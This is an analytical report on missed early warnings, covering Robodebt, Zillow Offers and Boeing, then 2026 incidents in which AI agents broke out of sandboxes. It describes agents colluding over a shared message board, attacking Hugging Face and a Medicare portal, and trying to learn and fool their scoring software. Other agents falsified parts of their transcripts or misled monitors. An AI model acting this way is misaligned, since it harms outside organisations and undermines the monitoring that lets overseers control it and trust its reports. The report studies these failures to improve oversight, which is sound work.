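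Further warnings came from people who received the debts. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside a debt because averaging did not prove that it existed. Similar decisions followed, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* counts these among numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. But decisions at that level were private and bound the department only in the case at hand. The department didn't appeal against Carney's rulings, so they didn't lead to a public ruling on the method.

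The scheme ended when a recipient took the government to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in court that her debt was invalid. By then the scheme had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. That is about $4,000 per person, or $33 million a month since July 2015. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

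Robodebt therefore differs from the other failures because only the official recognition, in November 2019, was sudden. By then the system had been producing false debts for more than four years. The errors were common enough that officials could have found them without an early-warning indicator, by taking a few hundred debts at random, obtaining the payslips and counting how many debts were wrong. The scheme's own financial results would not have revealed the errors, because a false debt that somebody paid looked like a saving.

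The legal advice addressed whether the method was lawful, and the tribunal decisions showed that it failed in particular cases. A single decision could have been a mistake or depended on unusual facts, but a series of decisions against the same method was much harder to dismiss. Neither warning stopped the scheme. In the preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Commissioner criticises the scheme's rushed start, the lack of interest in whether it was legal, and the "dishonesty and collusion" used to hide its lack of a legal basis.

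Earlier governments had also used averaging, as ministers pointed out in defending the scheme. But a long-standing practice can still be unlawful, and automation spread this one to far more people with fewer checks. Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet, told the Commission that he had relied on his department's advice that no new law was necessary. He rejected the Commission's findings against him.

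In 2020 the government promised to refund about $720 million that people had paid. A class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs a website that lists homes and estimates their value. Through Zillow Offers, it used similar software to make cash offers for houses, then repaired and resold the ones it bought. Owners got a quick sale, and Zillow hoped to profit by buying and selling many houses.

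Purchases grew much faster than sales. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021. In October Zillow stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year and, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), blamed a labour shortage. On 2 November it announced that it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

Zillow (2021) told investors that it had written down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each house it bought that quarter. The company was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by roughly 8%. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought but had contracted to buy before it stopped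 making new offers.

### Buying the houses one has overvalued

A company that buys houses can lose money even if its pricing model is right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Economists call this the winner's curse when it happens in auctions. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $20,000. If each owner knows the true value and accepts any offer above it, the company buys half of the houses and overpays by an average of about $16,000 per house.

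Now suppose price growth slows and the software doesn't adjust for it, so its offers are $20,000 too high on average. The share of owners who accept rises from 50% to 84%, and the average overpayment rises to about $25,800. For the same number of offers, the total overpayment is 2.7 times as large. The company's managers see purchases rise by 68%, which they could easily mistake for success.

A rising acceptance rate could therefore be an early warning, and the company would know the rate within days, long before it resold the houses. But it would give a false alarm whenever more owners accepted for a harmless reason, such as better advertising. The company could check by having people value a random sample of the houses it had just agreed to buy.

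Zillow's published figures fit this explanation but don't prove it. They show how many homes it bought, how much value it wrote off and that it overpaid, but not how much of the overpayment came from the software and how much from managers' decisions. Former employees told reporters that managers had raised the company's offers so that it could buy more homes and catch up with a rival, Opendoor, and had limited pricing staff's ability to lower them. Shareholders later made similar claims in a lawsuit. If the former employees are right, some staff saw the danger before the write-down, and the main failure was management's. But their accounts are weaker evidence than the company's financial statements.

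Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices were far less predictable than the company had expected. Zillow also said that it had always offered sellers a fair market price, and that the business could be consistently profitable only at a scale that required too much capital (ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*). The labour shortage was at least partly real, since Zillow told investors that limited capacity had delayed sales, but slow sales alone wouldn't explain why it had paid too much for houses.

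Zillow did act before the losses threatened its survival. It still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments when it closed the business.

### Where the warnings stopped

The obstacle was different at different stages, even within a single case.

| Warning | Date | What went wrong | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New failure analysis after Boeing changed MCAS | Before March 2017 | Nobody made it | At least 19 months before the first crash |
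| Boeing test pilot's slow response | November 2012 | Boeing has no record of passing it to the FAA | Nearly 6 years before the first crash |
| Lion Air near miss | 28 October 2018 | The captain's report left out the main fact | 1 day before the first crash |
| FAA estimate of 15 crashes | 3 December 2018 | The FAA relied on pilots until the fix was ready | 97 days before the second crash |
| Legal advice on averaging | November 2014 | The department apparently kept it to itself | About 8 months before the first debts |
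| Tribunal decisions | From March 2017 | The department kept using the method | Up to 32 months before the scheme ended |
| Overpayment for houses | By autumn 2021 | Zillow recognised it after buying thousands | Too late to avoid the write-down |

Better detection would have helped most in the first and last of these cases. In the others, somebody already had the information but overlooked or withheld it, and the same people could have done the same with findings from a more sensitive instrument.

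The operators may also have responded differently partly because of who bore the losses. Zillow's overpayments reduced its own profits, and it closed the business within weeks of halting purchases. Robodebt's errors fell on welfare recipients while the government recorded the savings, and the scheme lasted more than four years. Boeing eventually suffered large losses too, but only after the crashes. Three cases can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that when an operator doesn't bear the losses from a system's errors, someone outside the organization needs to count those errors.

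A fixed limit can make a warning harder to ignore, and could have done so at Knight Capital. The National Academies oppose a fixed threshold for grounding aircraft because the FAA Administrator needs room for judgement, but they consider it critical that the Administrator sees and understands estimates with serious consequences. A rule could ensure this without grounding aircraft automatically. For example, any estimate above a stated level could go to the Administrator within a day, and the Administrator would have to record the reasons for letting the aircraft fly. The Inspector General recommended part of this, asking the FAA to document how it makes key safety decisions such as whether to ground an aircraft, and the FAA agreed.

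## Case reports on AI agents in 2026

OpenAI's staff also saw signs of danger weeks before a failure. In July 2026, the company was testing AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps on their own. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Similar events involving other developers' models came to light over the next four months. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that ran the agents, so it can't show what those companies failed to notice.

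### How long each event took to come to light

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | First known disclosure | Time from event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests | From April | Anthropic, by 30 July | 30 July, to the public | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, to the agency | 83 days |
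| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19 July | 20 July, to Hugging Face | 9 days |
| Agents in an outside experiment probed Epoch AI's website | 20 October | Epoch AI, while it was under way | By 16 November, to the public | Up to 27 days |

The Hugging Face attack came to light fastest, largely because the victim noticed it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool raised an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems. Staff connected the two attacks a day later, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, according to OpenAI's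 technical report on the incident.

The Medicare case took much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from documents released in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved non-public files. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the date as 18 June and reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

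The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia 29 days later, and the agency took five more days to find the email, confirm the flaw and close the portal. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

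The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Fortune (2026). If the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of an incident, a similar rule could have shortened the 29 days in the Medicare case, but not the 54 days.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* reports that setup errors left the tests with a route to the internet, while the models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the tests dated back to April and that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

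In the October case, the research company Trajectory Labs provoked the behaviour by asking agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist and telling them never to give up. About 40 agents then probed the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test, and sent 36,411 requests in three hours to a test address that Epoch had prepared. These details are less certain than the others because they come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a BleepingComputer report. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The experiment shows that agents can behave this way under pressure, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

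Some smaller events took even longer to become public. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a model had uploaded a file to a public hosting service in October 2025 so it could cite the file as a source. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after they happened.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

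The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software. From 12 May, agents in training left messages for one another on that service, and they later used it to reach the internet.

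| Date | Sign | Response | Time before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board in early July | 46 days |
| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop | 14 days |
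| 5 July | The shared service had gone down, and staff found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and resumed tests on 7 July | 6 days |

The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that staff didn't notice the agents' collusion for weeks. But OpenAI's later account suggests that underestimating the collusion was a bigger problem than failing to detect it. One team saw the messages about two weeks after they began, and the staff who answered the June alert worked out what the agents were doing but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the test.

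That decision is easier to understand in a test of hacking skill, where staff expect to see hacking. OpenAI's report does not give the number of similar alerts that were false, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, because the agents had taken control of a system outside the test.

OpenAI then fixed the flaw, but the agents still tended to look for others. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again by a different route. Some of these agents ran on a research model that had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available.

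The events of May and June were near misses, though not entirely harmless. On 26 May, agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and wrote files to the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but both involved the same kind of trespass on Hugging Face's site.

Some agents at OpenAI completed training tasks by breaking into parts of the system they weren't supposed to use, and the software rewarded them for it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing a task, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did. Training could therefore turn a near miss into a habit, whereas a near miss in aviation doesn't make the next aircraft more dangerous.

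### What had been growing

OpenAI later reviewed the chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before acting) that the main model behind the attack produced during training. Attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent during one training run. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply, so someone tracking only the total would have missed the change. This is good evidence that risk was accumulating, although OpenAI found it by searching old records for behaviour it had since learned to recognise.

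Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the message board. OpenAI gave some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy, to measure their full abilities. Impossible tasks also led agents to the board. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI could have counted the unsolved tasks from its own test results before the attack.

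The number of agents mattered because they could share what they found. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Over 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message on 8 July, and roughly 1,200 had used it by 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

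If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, a developer that tests a few hundred agents will probably see no escapes. With 10,000 agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets out, and if it can tell the others how, they can all follow. This is a common-mode failure, and it becomes more likely as the number of agents grows, even if no single agent becomes more capable.

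OpenAI has published no comparable figures for how the number of agents, the length of their tasks or their access to tools changed before July. Growth in all three is plausible but inferred, as is the idea that staff had come to trust the sandboxes too much. OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and it had focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding work instead of tests like ExploitGym. This shows that OpenAI relied heavily on isolation, but not that its reliance was increasing.

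The number of known incidents is an even weaker guide. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of them by late September. Companies had started searching old records by then, so the count would have risen even if agents were behaving no worse. As with public incident registers, calculating a rate would require knowing how many runs the companies searched.

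### OpenAI's explanation and its critics

OpenAI described the July attack as "an outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their task. That combination explains why the attack was so large. But it looks less rare in light of OpenAI's own timeline, because agents with impossible tasks had been persisting, exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May.

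Accounts also differ somewhat on what the agents were after. OpenAI's report says they were looking for solutions to the test. In METR's account, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the scoring software worked, so that agents could fool it. The agents could already produce the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR's account is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

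METR's investigators had more than 1,000 full transcripts, but they spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. The agreement covered events up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own response. It also let OpenAI remove non-public information, although the investigators say that every important removal was mentioned. They acknowledged that, while drafting the report, they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations into root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work.

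Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI's report confirms that on 19 July agents gained administrator control of a group of its servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. The report doesn't give enough information to judge what share of the company's infrastructure those servers made up.

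A manager at a cybersecurity company is less alarmed, arguing in the TechRadar article that the affected organisations found these weaknesses during tests, before criminals could use similar methods widely. This is a reasonable point about the flaws, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test, and the Medicare portal stayed open to anyone else who might have found the same flaw.

Two members of Congress asked OpenAI after the July attack whether it knew of similar cases. Fortune reports that one of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

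### Can a monitor read the agents' reasoning?

OpenAI's main new early-warning indicator is a monitor that reads agents' chains of thought and actions. The company says that if its current monitor had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is ample time for staff who can stop a test at once. But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include a false-alarm rate. If a monitor wrongly flagged only one run in a million, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms.

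Agents' transcripts could also become a less reliable signal. In July the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the scoring software, which made them easy to catch. But they worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR's investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. Both statements may be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR evaluated. Any monitor has to use a record that the agents can't alter.

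In November, Axios reported that some unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. The claim comes from unnamed sources and was published without test results, according to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. If the claim is correct, a lack of warnings from monitors is weak evidence that an agent is behaving well.

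### What changed after the attack

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs within six hours of the alert on 19 July, and by the next day it had blocked new ones. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if the new monitor alerts them to a serious problem and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A similar rule in June would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the breach, because staff already knew that the activity was real.

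In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. In the earlier illustration, a 100-fold reduction would lower the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents gets out from 63% to about 1%. The chance would return to 63% if the company ran a million agents.

On 16 September OpenAI introduced a process for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but complex cases, particularly those involving other organisations, can take longer. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases both involved other organisations, so the deadlines may not apply to the events that matter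 most to outsiders. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the process a step in the right direction but noted that it is internal and voluntary.

OpenAI has since disclosed at least one clear near miss. On 18 November it reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. The company suspects the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. A register based on news of actual harm would have missed this event.

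### The September pause and the shelved release

OpenAI responded faster to a warning in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. By 25 September the company had stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites, so the September event may not have been the only reason. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts this as OpenAI's second pause in training its most capable models since July.

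Days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. The tests measured the behaviour that had caused the trouble in July, and OpenAI acted on the results before the public had access to the model.

Nobody can know whether this decision prevented any harm. Suppose one in five new models would cause a serious incident if released, and a developer's tests flag 80% of those models and 20% of the others. Out of 100 models, the tests would flag 16 dangerous ones and 16 harmless ones. A developer that shelved all 32 would never find out which 16 were harmless. It could learn more by running the shelved models in realistic simulations, but the simulations would have to be properly isolated.

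Shelving a model's release does not remove the risk from using it internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never meant for release, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal.
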